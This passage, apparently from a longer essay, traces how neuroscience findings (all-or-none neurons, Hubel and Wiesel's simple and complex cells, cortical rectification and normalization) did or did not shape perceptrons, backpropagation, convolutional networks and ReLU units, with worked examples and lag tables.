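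Adding two hidden units lets the network compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, and the other fires only if both are. The output unit has a threshold of one half and gives the first hidden unit a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1. It receives 1 and fires when one input is on, but receives 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire when both are on.

Rosenblatt knew this in general form. He proved that a perceptron with a large enough middle layer can realise every classification of its input patterns, and left readers to confirm that a network without a middle layer cannot. His proof used one association unit for every possible pattern, which he admitted was uneconomical. The Mark I, with its 400 photocells, would have needed $2^{400}$ units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

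Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits on networks with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each intermediate unit receives input from a limited part of the image. Such a network cannot determine whether the number of lit points is odd, a generalisation of XOR, unless at least one intermediate unit connects to every point. To determine whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs units that connect to more and more points as the image grows. These limits apply to machines that combine small pieces of local evidence, and they were new to people who had hoped such machines would be enough. The book's reputation for having proved that neural networks were a dead end overstates these results.

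Minsky and Papert made an informed but incorrect guess that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". They did not prove that such networks were impossible to train, and it was common knowledge that these networks could compute XOR and parity.

Accounts differ on how much the book damaged the field. Wenz's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes Nils Nilsson, who worked on early AI at Stanford, as saying that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody in the 1960s could work out how to train several layers. Minsky and Papert defended the book in much the same way in 1988. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran has argued that the rise of rival, rule-based AI, with its own funding and institutions, also affected how people read the book's proofs. None of these explanations depends on a lack of knowledge about the brain.

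### Rosenblatt's attempt to train the middle layer

Rosenblatt tried to solve the training problem with a method he called "back-propagating error correction". The problem was difficult because the experimenter knows the correct state of each response unit but not of any association unit. He limited himself to local information: the signals a unit receives, the strengths of its outgoing connections, and the errors at the units they lead to.

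His procedure works backwards from the response units. If an association unit is active and is pushing a response in the wrong direction, the procedure signals it to turn off with a fixed probability. If the unit is silent and would have helped, the procedure signals it to turn on with another probability. It also turns on some units that would not help, with a third, smaller probability, so that none drops out permanently. The ordinary error-driven rule then changes the unit's incoming connections.

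Rosenblatt explained the heavy reliance on chance with an example in which two association units start with identical weights. Any deterministic rule that uses only local information treats them identically, so they stay identical, although the solution requires them to differ. Modern networks avoid the same problem by starting from random weights.

He proved that his method finds a solution, if one exists, in finite time with probability 1. This guarantee is weak because, as he pointed out, changing every connection at random until the errors stop would also succeed eventually, provided the weights stay within bounds. Neither method calculates how far to change a weight deep in the network, or how much the change would help.

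Gradient descent requires a slope, but the output of an all-or-none unit is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. A small change in an incoming weight usually changes nothing, so the derivative is zero and the backward calculation multiplies every error by zero. The smooth curve that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used in 1986 has a slope of $y(1-y)$, where $y$ is the unit's output. This slope is 0.25 in the middle and never quite reaches zero. Objectors to gradient descent pointed out that real neurons send discrete signals. The all-or-none output was the property that McCulloch and Pitts had taken most directly from physiology, and their successors had to give it up before they could train a hidden layer.

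Engineers had already found a way to avoid the jump when training a single layer. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff at Stanford trained a device called ADALINE by gradient descent on the squared error, which they measured before the threshold instead of after it. This method is not enough to train a network with a hidden layer.

### Backpropagation before neural networks

The calculation that solved the problem first appeared in aerospace engineering. In 1960 Henry Kelley published a gradient method for finding the best flight path, and Arthur Bryson published related work a year later. A flight consists of many short stages, each starting where the last one ended, and the engineer wants to improve the final result, such as the fuel used. Working backwards from the end, the engineer can calculate how much a small change to the controls at each stage would alter that result. With layers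 in place of stages and weights in place of controls, this is essentially the backward pass of a neural network. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived the method using only the chain rule of calculus, which is about three centuries old.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student interested in how rounding errors build up in long computations, gave the method its general and efficient form in his 1970 master's thesis. His technique, now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, breaks any computation into elementary steps, records them, and then works backward through them to obtain the derivative of the result with respect to every input. Measuring the effect of a million weights by changing them one at a time would require running the network a million times, while the reverse pass produces all million derivatives with roughly the computation of a few runs.

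Paul Werbos has said that he developed backpropagation in 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard, while trying to express Freud's idea of a flow of psychic energy mathematically. His 1974 thesis was about forecasting in the social sciences, and by his account the method's first practical application was a model for predicting nationalism. In 1982, after years of difficulty getting the method published, he applied it to multilayer networks in the way that became standard.

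David Rumelhart derived backpropagation again at about that time, unaware of the earlier work. Existing networks adjusted only their final layer. Rumelhart's collaborator Jay McClelland told Stanford HAI that Geoffrey Hinton suggested making the reduction of error an explicit goal and deriving a procedure to achieve it, and that the backward error signal came out of the derivation. McClelland thinks it was Rumelhart and Hinton's demonstrations of what the method could do that drew people's interest.

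Physiology appears only in the background to that story. McClelland had trained in sensory neurophysiology, and had concluded from single-cell recordings in cats that perception is graded and sensitive to context, and does not follow explicit rules. This helps explain why the group worked on networks when most of their colleagues worked on symbols and grammars, but it does not explain the learning rule.

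In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg presented NETtalk, an early success for backpropagation in which a network learned to pronounce English text. Sejnowski had also tried a more brain-like method, the Boltzmann machine, whose learning rule compares how often pairs of connected units are active together in two different conditions. This rule is much closer to Hebb's idea because the change in each connection depends only on the two units it joins. Sejnowski chose backpropagation because it was considerably faster.

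### Does the brain do something similar?

Francis Crick, who had turned from DNA to neuroscience, made the best-known version of the objection that real neurons have no way to send errors backwards. In 1989 he called it very unlikely that information travels rapidly back along an axon from its synapses. McClelland told Stanford HAI that the brain also differs in that activity flows in both directions at once and many regions influence one another. Hinton spent much of his later career looking for more plausible alternatives to backpropagation.

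Crick's point counts against the brain using backpropagation exactly, but not against it using an approximation. Separate nerve fibres could carry the error signals, for instance. In 2003 Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung showed that a two-phase version of Hebb's rule, in a network with weak feedback connections, makes nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation. Such results show that a brain with the right circuit could approximate backpropagation using local rules. Matching its performance has been harder. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that feedback alignment, the variant with fixed random return weights, and another biologically motivated method did well on handwritten digits but fell far behind backpropagation on large collections of photographs.

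The most direct evidence so far comes from a mouse experiment that Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT released in 2023. The mice turned a striped pattern on a screen by changing the activity of two small groups of neurons in their cortex. One group turned the pattern towards the rewarded angle and the other turned it away. The researchers recorded from the neurons' cell bodies and from their outermost dendrites, where feedback from other brain areas arrives. The difference between the two recordings contained information about reward and error. Its sign depended on which group a neuron belonged to, and predicted whether that neuron would become more or less active as the mouse learned.

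A single reward signal broadcast to all neurons could not produce that pattern. Each cell seems to get a teaching signal suited to its own role, which is the main thing backpropagation provides. But other algorithms provide it too, and nobody has shown that the brain calculates these signals by passing derivatives back through several layers. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 for a different principle, in which neural activity first settles into the pattern that learning should produce and the synapses then change to preserve it. In their simulations, this reproduced several results from experiments on people and rats. I doubt that the brain uses literal backpropagation, but the old view that the cortex has nothing like it is also losing support. If researchers do find an approximation, the idea will have traveled from machine learning to neuroscience, because the algorithm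 was in use decades before anyone looked for it in dendrites.

### The dates

For the threshold unit, the all-or-none principle in nerve is a reasonable starting point:

| Event | Year | Lag from 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: the all-or-none impulse | 1914 | – |
| Model: McCulloch and Pitts | 1943 | 29 years |
| First working use: the Mark I perceptron | about 1960 | about 46 years |
| Wide adoption, in graded form | 2012 | 98 years |

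The date for first working use rests on a lenient standard, since reading block letters in a laboratory is barely a practical task. Much of the 98 years was spent waiting for a training method and then for faster hardware.

Adjustable connections do not fit a simple measure of the lag from finding to adoption. The perceptron came 15 years before the reports of long-term potentiation, so a lag from the physiological finding would be negative. Counting from Hebb's book gives nine years, but that measures the time from a theory rather than a finding. Backpropagation has no finding date from which to calculate a lag.

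Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020), in *Crossing the Cleft*, cite the perceptron as an example of how heavily neuroscience has influenced AI. The documents from 1943 and 1962 leave little doubt that the perceptron's basic unit came from neuroscience. However, the learning rule that made multilayer networks of these units useful came from calculus and control theory, and had no counterpart in the physiology of the time.

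## From visual receptive fields to convolutional networks

Backpropagation first became useful on images in networks whose wiring is more plausibly biological in origin than backpropagation itself. That wiring goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, the part of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes.

### Recording from the cat's visual cortex

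The receptive field of a visual cell is the area of the retina, or of the scene in front of the eye, where light can change the cell's firing. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler showed that the cells that carry signals out of a cat's retina have round fields with a centre and a surround. In some cells, light in the centre raises firing and light in the surround suppresses it, and in others the effects are reversed. These cells therefore respond well to a small round spot.

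Hubel and Wiesel began with the same spots and got almost no response from the cortex. According to *The life of the cortical column*, this changed in 1958, after they had spent several hours on one cell. When they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument that projected light into the cat's eye, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the slide's edge moving across the retina at a particular angle, rather than to the dot.

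In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) used tungsten electrodes to record from cells in the cortex of 24 anaesthetized cats whose eyes had been immobilized. They shone small spots of light at different places and mapped where the light raised or lowered each cell's firing. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. A common receptive field had a long, narrow excitatory strip with inhibitory areas on both sides, or an inhibitory strip with excitatory areas on both sides.

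One cell responded weakly to a round spot in the middle of its field and not at all to a spot that covered the whole field. An upright slit of light, 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long, made it fire strongly, but the same slit laid horizontally had no effect. This follows from the map, because an upright slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory flanks, while a horizontal one covers a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks.

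The larger study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), covered 303 cells in 40 cats. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of these as simple cells, whose responses they could usually predict from a map of excitatory and inhibitory areas. Tilting a slit of light by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened a simple cell's response greatly or abolished it. The count of simple cells is slightly uncertain, because they examined 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli and thought that some might have proved more complicated on further study.

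The other 70 were complex cells. A complex cell also needs a line or edge at a particular angle, but its exact position matters much less. One of them responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel could not map these cells with small spots, so they had to find the best stimulus for each by trial and error.

They proposed a hierarchy to account for both types. In their model, a simple cell receives signals from cells in the lateral geniculate body, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. These cells have round receptive fields arranged along a line, so a slit of light on that line excites all of them at once. A complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that share an orientation but have staggered positions, so an edge with that orientation excites at least one of them anywhere in the area.

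The complex cell is thus less selective than the cells that feed it. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that this might let a higher-level cell combine input from complex cells and respond to a whole shape wherever it appeared. The brain would then not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position. They had not recorded any such cell or traced the wiring between simple and complex cells. They called the scheme tentative and warned readers not to take it literally.

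### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a simulated network on that scheme. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) cites the 1962 paper and its 1965 sequel, calls the network's two kinds of unit S-cells and C-cells, and includes a diagram that matches its layers to stages of the visual system. These details are very clear documentary evidence that the earlier research influenced his design.

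Fukushima also knew that the hierarchy was partly wrong, because other physiologists had found complex cells that received input directly from the relay station, bypassing the simple cells. He kept the scheme as a description of the main flow of information and added higher stages to it. The extension had some support, since researchers had by then found cells in the monkey's temporal lobe that responded to shapes such as the silhouette of a monkey's hand, almost regardless of position or size.

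The neocognitron has an input of 16 by 16 points, followed by three pairs of layers. In each pair, the S-cells detect features in small neighbourhoods. Each C-cell takes input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at nearby positions, and responds strongly if at least one of them does. Every layer contains 24 planes, and all the S-cells in a plane detect the same feature in different places. The planes shrink from layer to layer, until each plane in the last layer is a single C-cell whose receptive field covers the whole image.

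Fukushima explained how the network works using the letter A. Early S-cells detect its pointed top and the two joints where the crossbar meets the legs. An S-cell in the second pair of layers responds if those three features are in roughly the right arrangement. The C-cells in between tolerate small shifts, so the joints can be slightly out of place. This tolerance grows with each stage, so a distorted A can still activate the final cell for A.

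The network learned without backpropagation and without labels. For each pattern, the S-cells that looked at the same small area competed, and those with the largest outputs became candidates. Each plane could supply only one winner, the candidate with the largest output in that plane. The winner's connections then grew in proportion to the activity arriving through them:

$$\Delta a_v = q\, c_v\, u_v$$

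Here $u_v$ is the activity of the input at offset $v$ from the centre of the winner's field, $c_v$ is a fixed factor that falls with distance from the centre, and $q$ sets the speed of learning. This is Hebb's rule restricted to winners. An inhibitory connection grew at the same time and made the cell respond less to patterns with the wrong features. The program then applied the same changes to every other S-cell in the plane. The connections from S-cells to C-cells never changed.

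Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, in random positions. Afterwards each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, which responded to no other digit. This remained true when the digits were shifted, moderately distorted or noisy. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only if he carefully adjusted its parameters and the way he presented the patterns. He attributed this difficulty to the small number of planes, and his computer didn't have enough memory for more.

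Copying the winner's changes across a whole plane is the least brain-like step. A synapse in one part of the cortex would have to strengthen because of activity somewhere else, and Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses do this. As indirect support, he cited experiments on fish and amphibians in which surgeons removed half of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain. When the nerve from the eye grew back, the whole retina formed an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. In Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, he recalled that this regrowth had inspired the shared connections. If so, the shared connections also have a biological source, though a different one from the cat recordings. The analogy is loose, because the regrowth shows that nerve fibres can restore their order but provides little evidence about whether their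 synapses have equal strengths.

### Convolution and weight sharing

Mathematicians already had a name for applying one set of weights at every position: convolution. Here is a small example with a row of eight pixels and a filter of three weights, −1, 2 and −1. The output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = -x_i + 2x_{i+1} - x_{i+2}$$

The filter has an excitatory centre and inhibitory flanks, like a simple cell in one dimension. If the third pixel has brightness 1 and the others 0, the first window, which covers pixels one to three, gives −1. The second window has the bright pixel in the middle and gives 2. A pooling step then divides the six outputs into two groups of three and keeps the largest value in each, playing the role of a complex cell.

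| Bright pixel | Filter outputs | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Third | −1, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Fourth | 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Fifth | 0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0 | 0, 2 |

When the bright pixel moves one place, so does the pattern of filter outputs. The first move leaves the pooled values unchanged, and the second shifts the response to the other group. If all eight pixels are equally bright, every output is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, much as diffuse light fails to drive most simple cells.

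The six output units have three connections each, 18 in total, but these connections share only three weights. Connecting every output to every pixel would require 48 weights. Backpropagation needs one change to train such a network. After computing the derivative for each of the 18 connections, it adds up those that belong to the same weight. An image requires a square filter instead of a row, and a practical network learns many filters at once, each of which produces its own feature map.

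### Handwritten zip codes

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined this architecture with backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. The handwritten digits came from zip codes on mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors had already located the zip codes and separated the digits, and the team scaled each digit to 16 by 16 pixels.

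The first layer had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, and each unit took input from a 5-by-5 patch of the image. The second layer averaged these outputs in 2-by-2 blocks, halving the resolution in each direction. Next came a layer with 12 feature maps, another averaging layer, and ten output units, one for each digit. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, so on average about 38 connections shared each parameter.

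Training took 30 passes through the data and about three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misclassified 3.4 per cent of 2,707 test digits. All the errors were on the 2,007 handwritten digits, which gives an error rate of about 4.6 per cent on handwriting. The team could reduce this to 1 per cent by rejecting the 9 per cent of digits that the network classified with the least confidence. About half of the misclassifications came from digits that the contractors' software had separated badly.

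A companion paper from the same year used only the handwritten digits and a slightly different network, which got 102 of the 2,007 test digits wrong. Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, calls that work the earliest real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation that he knows of. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* dates commercial adoption to the early 1990s, and later versions read cheques in cash machines.

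This network's link to the cat experiments is less direct than that of Fukushima's. LeCun and colleagues described their pairs of layers as "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", noting a similarity without saying it had influenced them, and they cited no physiology. They justified weight sharing on engineering grounds, arguing that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere, and credited the technique to a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. LeCun was more explicit in a 2015 review in *Nature*, where he, Bengio and Hinton wrote that simple and complex cells had directly inspired convolutional and pooling layers.

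### AlexNet

For two decades, convolutional networks remained a specialized tool. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered one in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognizing photographs. Their network, now known as AlexNet, learned from about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. It had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, around 23,000 times as many parameters as the zip code network. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

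The contest allowed each program five guesses per image. The Toronto entry missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which did not use a deep network. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, and one network alone had an error rate of about 18 per cent. Within a few years nearly all leading entries were convolutional networks.

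AlexNet had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, along with rectified units and a normalization layer, which have separate histories in neuroscience. The convolutional layers did most of the computation but, because of weight sharing, contained only about 4 per cent of the parameters. Many first-layer filters developed into detectors for edges and stripes at particular angles, although nobody had specified this. These filters resemble simple cells, but they came from training on photographs, without any data from a brain, so the resemblance is an example of convergence.

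### Finding or departure

Gershman's main evidence that engineers departed from the data on vision is weight sharing, which assumes that the receptive fields in a layer are shifted copies of one another. But in 1959 Hubel and Wiesel had described fields that differed in shape. Some had wide flanks and others narrow ones, some were symmetrical and others lopsided, and some had only two regions. The fields ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees, and some cells responded to only one eye while others responded to both. Gershman adds that fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze, citing a 1974 paper that Fukushima did not mention. The assumption was unrealistic but very useful in practice, because it left far fewer weights to learn.

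He could have made the last point about the data more strongly. The 1962 paper, which Fukushima did cite, already notes that field size tends to increase with distance from the centre of gaze.

The variety of shapes is weaker evidence than he suggests. A convolutional layer has many feature maps with different filters, and only the units within one map have to be copies, so a layer could include wide and narrow fields, symmetrical and lopsided ones, at every position. A systematic change in the mixture of fields from place to place would contradict weight sharing, and fields do change this way, growing larger away from the centre of gaze. The findings on orientation fit Fukushima's design better. Hubel and Wiesel found no orientation more common than others, and described each small region of the visual field as "represented over and over again in column after column", for one orientation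 after another. A bank of filters repeated across the image is a fair idealization of that, although it was Fukushima who made the copies identical.

Weight sharing reduced the number of weights in the first layer of the zip code network more than locality, the restriction of each unit to a small patch. The layer's 2,304 units would need about 590,000 weights if each were connected to all 256 pixels. Limiting each unit to a 5-by-5 patch and a threshold term reduces that to 59,904, a factor of about ten. Sharing weights within each of the four maps reduces it to 104, a further factor of 576.

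In an earlier paper, *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), LeCun compared the accuracy of several networks on a small set of digit images. An ordinary network with one hidden layer classified 87 per cent of the test images correctly. Local connections without weight sharing raised that to only 88.5 per cent, while sharing weights in one hidden layer gave 94 per cent and sharing them in two gave 98.4 per cent. The gain from each change is approximate, because there were only 160 test images and the networks differed in other ways too. The results still suggest that weight sharing, which departs from biology, mattered more than local connections, at least when training data were scarce.

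The opposing case rests on everything else in the design. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) traces three of the main ingredients to visual neuroscience: depth to the series of visual areas in the cortex, pooling to simple and complex cells, and convolution to retinotopy, the orderly map of the retina that the cortex preserves. The claim about pooling is the best supported, because Fukushima's C-cells are openly modelled on complex cells. Hierarchy comes from the same papers. The claim about convolution goes too far, because an orderly map is a reason to connect neighbouring points to the same unit, but not to give distant units identical weights.

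Even locality may have a source other than Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio trace it to the perceptron of the early 1960s, which they call almost simultaneous with that discovery. But Rosenblatt designed the perceptron as a model of the brain, so neuroscience would probably still deserve credit for the idea.

I think the most valuable idea to come from research on the visual cortex was the alternation of two operations, one that detects a feature and one that tolerates small changes in its position. An engineer might have thought of it without the experiments on cats, but it was not obvious, even to Fukushima. His earlier network, the cognitron of 1975, also had many layers and learned without supervision, but it treated the same pattern in two positions as two different patterns. The neocognitron overcame this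 by combining C-cells with shared connections. Without sharing, each position would have had to learn its own detectors, and the C-cells would have had no matching S-cells to pool.

The alternation was also the most speculative part of the 1962 paper. Hubel and Wiesel recorded the responses of single cells and guessed at the wiring that produced them. Fukushima built on this guess, though he knew it was incomplete. It is still incomplete as neuroscience. According to Gershman, models based on Hubel and Wiesel's description account for surprisingly little of the activity in the early visual cortex, and newer network models of those areas do only slightly better than untrained networks.

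### Convolution alongside transformers

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Attention lets each patch use information from any other, starting in the first layer. The model was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, but it matched or beat them after pretraining on up to 300 million images. The built-in structure of convolutional networks had compensated for limited data, and with enough data a network could learn what it needed without that structure.

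The transformer kept weight sharing, since it applies the same weights to every patch. It dropped the local receptive fields that grow from layer to layer and the pooling between them, the parts with the clearest roots in the visual cortex. Some of its successors restored them. The Swin Transformer of 2021, for example, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers. ConvNeXt, published in 2022, instead updated a purely convolutional network with design choices borrowed from transformers, and it performed about as well as Swin.

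Transformers now lead much of computer vision, especially in systems that combine images with text. Convolutional networks are still common where data, memory or power is limited, such as in medical imaging and on phones. Many larger systems combine convolutional layers with attention.

### Counting from 1962

The best date for the finding is 1962, because that year's paper introduced complex cells and the hierarchy, both of which Fukushima needed. The date of the model is more debatable. In 1969 he published a layered network with hand-designed detectors for lines and their ends, also based on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. If that counts as the first model, the lag was only seven years. The table uses 1980, when he modelled the full alternation of simple and complex cells in a network that could recognize patterns.

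| Event | Year | Lag from 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: complex cells and the proposed hierarchy | 1962 | – |
| Model: the neocognitron | 1980 | 18 years |
| First working use: handwritten zip codes | 1989 | 27 years |
| Wide adoption: after AlexNet | 2012 | 50 years |

Almost half of the 50 years passed after LeCun's team had a network that could read real mail.

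## From cortical rectification and divisive normalization to deep network layers

LeCun's 1989 zip code network passed each unit's total input through an S-shaped curve, whereas AlexNet set negative totals to zero and left positive ones unchanged, an operation called rectification. Two of AlexNet's layers also divided each unit's output by a quantity that grew with the outputs of its neighbours, a form of divisive normalization. Cells in the visual cortex do something like both, but the two operations reached machine learning by different routes.

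### A firing rate cannot be negative

In 1926 Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman recorded from a single sensory nerve fibre in a frog's muscle and found that it fired faster under a heavier load. If spikes per second carry the information, the signal cannot fall below zero. A cell that is nearly silent at rest, as many in the cortex are, can signal that a stimulus matches its preferred pattern but has almost no way to signal the opposite.

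The simplest formula with this property is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$y = \max(0, x)$$

A rectifying unit turns a total input of 3 into 3, and −3 into 0. The American mathematician Alston Householder analysed networks of nerve fibres with this kind of response in 1941. In *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, Fukushima (1969) used such units in a network based on animal vision. He designed the network by hand, so no error signal had to pass back through the units.

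Richard Hahnloser and colleagues built rectification into a chip, described in *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit* (2000). The chip had one inhibitory neuron and a ring of 16 excitatory neurons whose output currents could never be negative. Given two equal stimuli at well-separated points on the ring, the circuit responded to one and completely suppressed the other, but the size of its response still followed the size of the stimulus. Rectification allows this combination because a silenced neuron drops out of the feedback loops, and the remaining neurons behave like a linear amplifier. The chip was a model of the cortex and did not learn, though machine-learning researchers later cited Hahnloser's work on such networks.

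### Why S-shaped units lose the gradient

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of every unit on its path, and for the logistic curve of the 1986 networks that slope, $y(1-y)$, never exceeds 0.25. Take a chain with one unit per layer and set every weight to 1, so that only the slopes matter:

| Unit | Slope | Signal left after 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, output 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
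| Logistic, output 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.000006 | 0.00000000003 |
| Rectified, active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rectified, silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the logistic chain, the lowest layers receive almost no information about how to change, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. The hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve, has a slope of 1 at its centre, but the slope falls to 0.07 at a total input of 2. Larger weights do not reliably solve the problem. A weight of 4 offsets a slope of 0.25, but it also magnifies the signal sent to the next unit and tends to push that unit onto the flat part of its curve. At a total input of 4, the logistic slope is 0.018.

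Rectified units prevent the activation curve from shrinking the error signal, but the weights can still shrink or enlarge it. Ten successive weights of 0.5 reduce the signal to about a thousandth, and ten weights of 2 multiply it by 1,024. A silent unit blocks the signal completely, as McCulloch and Pitts's all-or-none unit did. This need not matter in a wide layer, because the error can travel through the active units.

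### How the rectified unit came back

In 2009 Kevin Jarrett, Yann LeCun and two colleagues at New York University compared designs for convolutional networks and found that rectification of some kind was critical for recognizing objects in photographs. They tried $\max(0,x)$, which they called the "positive part", and the absolute value of an S-shaped curve. Their explanation was that, without rectification, a pooling layer that averages neighbouring filter outputs lets a +1 and a −1 cancel, giving the same result as if neither output had been there.

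The following year Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, reached the same function from statistics. They started with a unit that is either on or off and switches on at random, with a probability that depends on its total input. They then imagined infinitely many copies with the same weights but rising thresholds (0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on), and added up the probabilities that each copy is on. For a total input of 2, the sum is about 2.12. The smooth function $\log(1+e^x)$ approximates this sum, giving about 2.13, and a rectified unit gives 2 with far less computation.

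Nair and Hinton tested rectified units on images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. A network with two hidden layers of rectified units misclassified 17.6 per cent of the test images, compared with 23.6 per cent for one with on-off units. Pre-training, a preliminary stage of learning without labels, reduced these error rates to 15.2 and 18.8 per cent. Rectified units without a bias term also suit images because doubling the brightness of the whole image doubles their output, while inactive units stay at zero. Nair and Hinton mention biology in their derivation only in passing, when they remark that staggered thresholds make the units more interesting as models of real neurons.

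Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) argued at length from biology in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They cited evidence that cortical neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate, and an estimate that only 1 to 4 per cent of the brain's neurons are active at once. A logistic unit with small starting weights, by contrast, outputs about half its maximum. In their networks of three hidden layers, between 68 and 83 per cent of the hidden outputs were exactly zero, depending on the image collection. Without pre-training, rectified units had lower error rates than hyperbolic tangents on all four collections. The difference was small on handwritten digits (1.43 against 1.57 per cent) and larger on a harder set of distorted characters (32.6 against 36.5 per cent). Pre-training, which most people then thought deep networks needed, barely improved the rectified networks when labels were plentiful.

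In a footnote to the same paper, Glorot and colleagues report that they also tried a rescaled version of the leaky integrate-and-fire curve, a common neuroscience formula for a neuron's firing rate. It matched the physiology more closely than a straight line but generalized worse, which limits how much credit can go to biology.

AlexNet made the rectified linear unit famous. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that described AlexNet, took the unit's name from Nair and Hinton and justified the choice by showing that networks with rectified units trained several times faster than equivalents with hyperbolic tangents. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they couldn't otherwise have experimented with such large networks. Within a year, Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013) reported in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* that replacing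 logistic units with rectified ones also made speech recognition networks faster to train and better at generalizing.

Physiology clearly influenced Fukushima's 1969 network and Glorot and colleagues' case for the rectified linear unit. The work that led to AlexNet looks more like it reached the same idea independently. The reasons given there were statistical convenience and training speed, and Jarrett's team and Nair and Hinton had both tried the unit before anyone in deep learning argued for it mainly on biological grounds.

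### Dividing by the neighbours' activity

A simple cell's response levels off as the contrast of a striped pattern rises, whereas the response of a filter followed by rectification would double each time the contrast doubled. In 1982, Duane Albrecht and David Hamilton published recordings from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys in which cells levelled off even when shown patterns that excited them only weakly. They did so well below the firing rates they could reach with their preferred patterns, which did not fit the explanation that cells level off because they have reached their maximum rate. In the same year, Concetta Morrone, David Burr and Lamberto Maffei reported that stripes at an angle that did not excite a cell could suppress its response to stripes that did. Both results suggest that something outside the cell reduces its response as the overall contrast rises.

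Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, accounted for such results with a model in which cells inhibit one another by division. Let $E_i$ be the drive to cell $i$, which is its rectified filter output squared. The response is

$$R_i = \frac{E_i}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j E_j}$$

where the sum covers a pool of nearby cells, including cell $i$ itself, and $\sigma^2$ is a constant. Suppose the pool has three cells with different preferred angles and the constant is 2. Doubling the contrast doubles each filter output and therefore quadruples each drive.

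| Stimulus | Drives | Denominator | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes at half contrast | 1.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.06 |
| Stripes at normal contrast | 6, 3, 1 | 12 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.08 |
| Stripes at double contrast | 24, 12, 4 | 42 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.10 |
| Normal contrast, plus stripes that excite only the third cell | 6, 3, 13 | 24 | 0.25, 0.13, 0.54 |

The drives rise sixteenfold from half to double contrast, but the first cell's response less than doubles. The cells keep a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1 throughout, so the pattern of activity still indicates the angle of the stripes. Adding the extra stripes halves the first cell's response, although its own drive doesn't change. Researchers have since found similar division in so many neural systems that some call it a canonical computation of the brain.

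### From a model of the cortex to AlexNet

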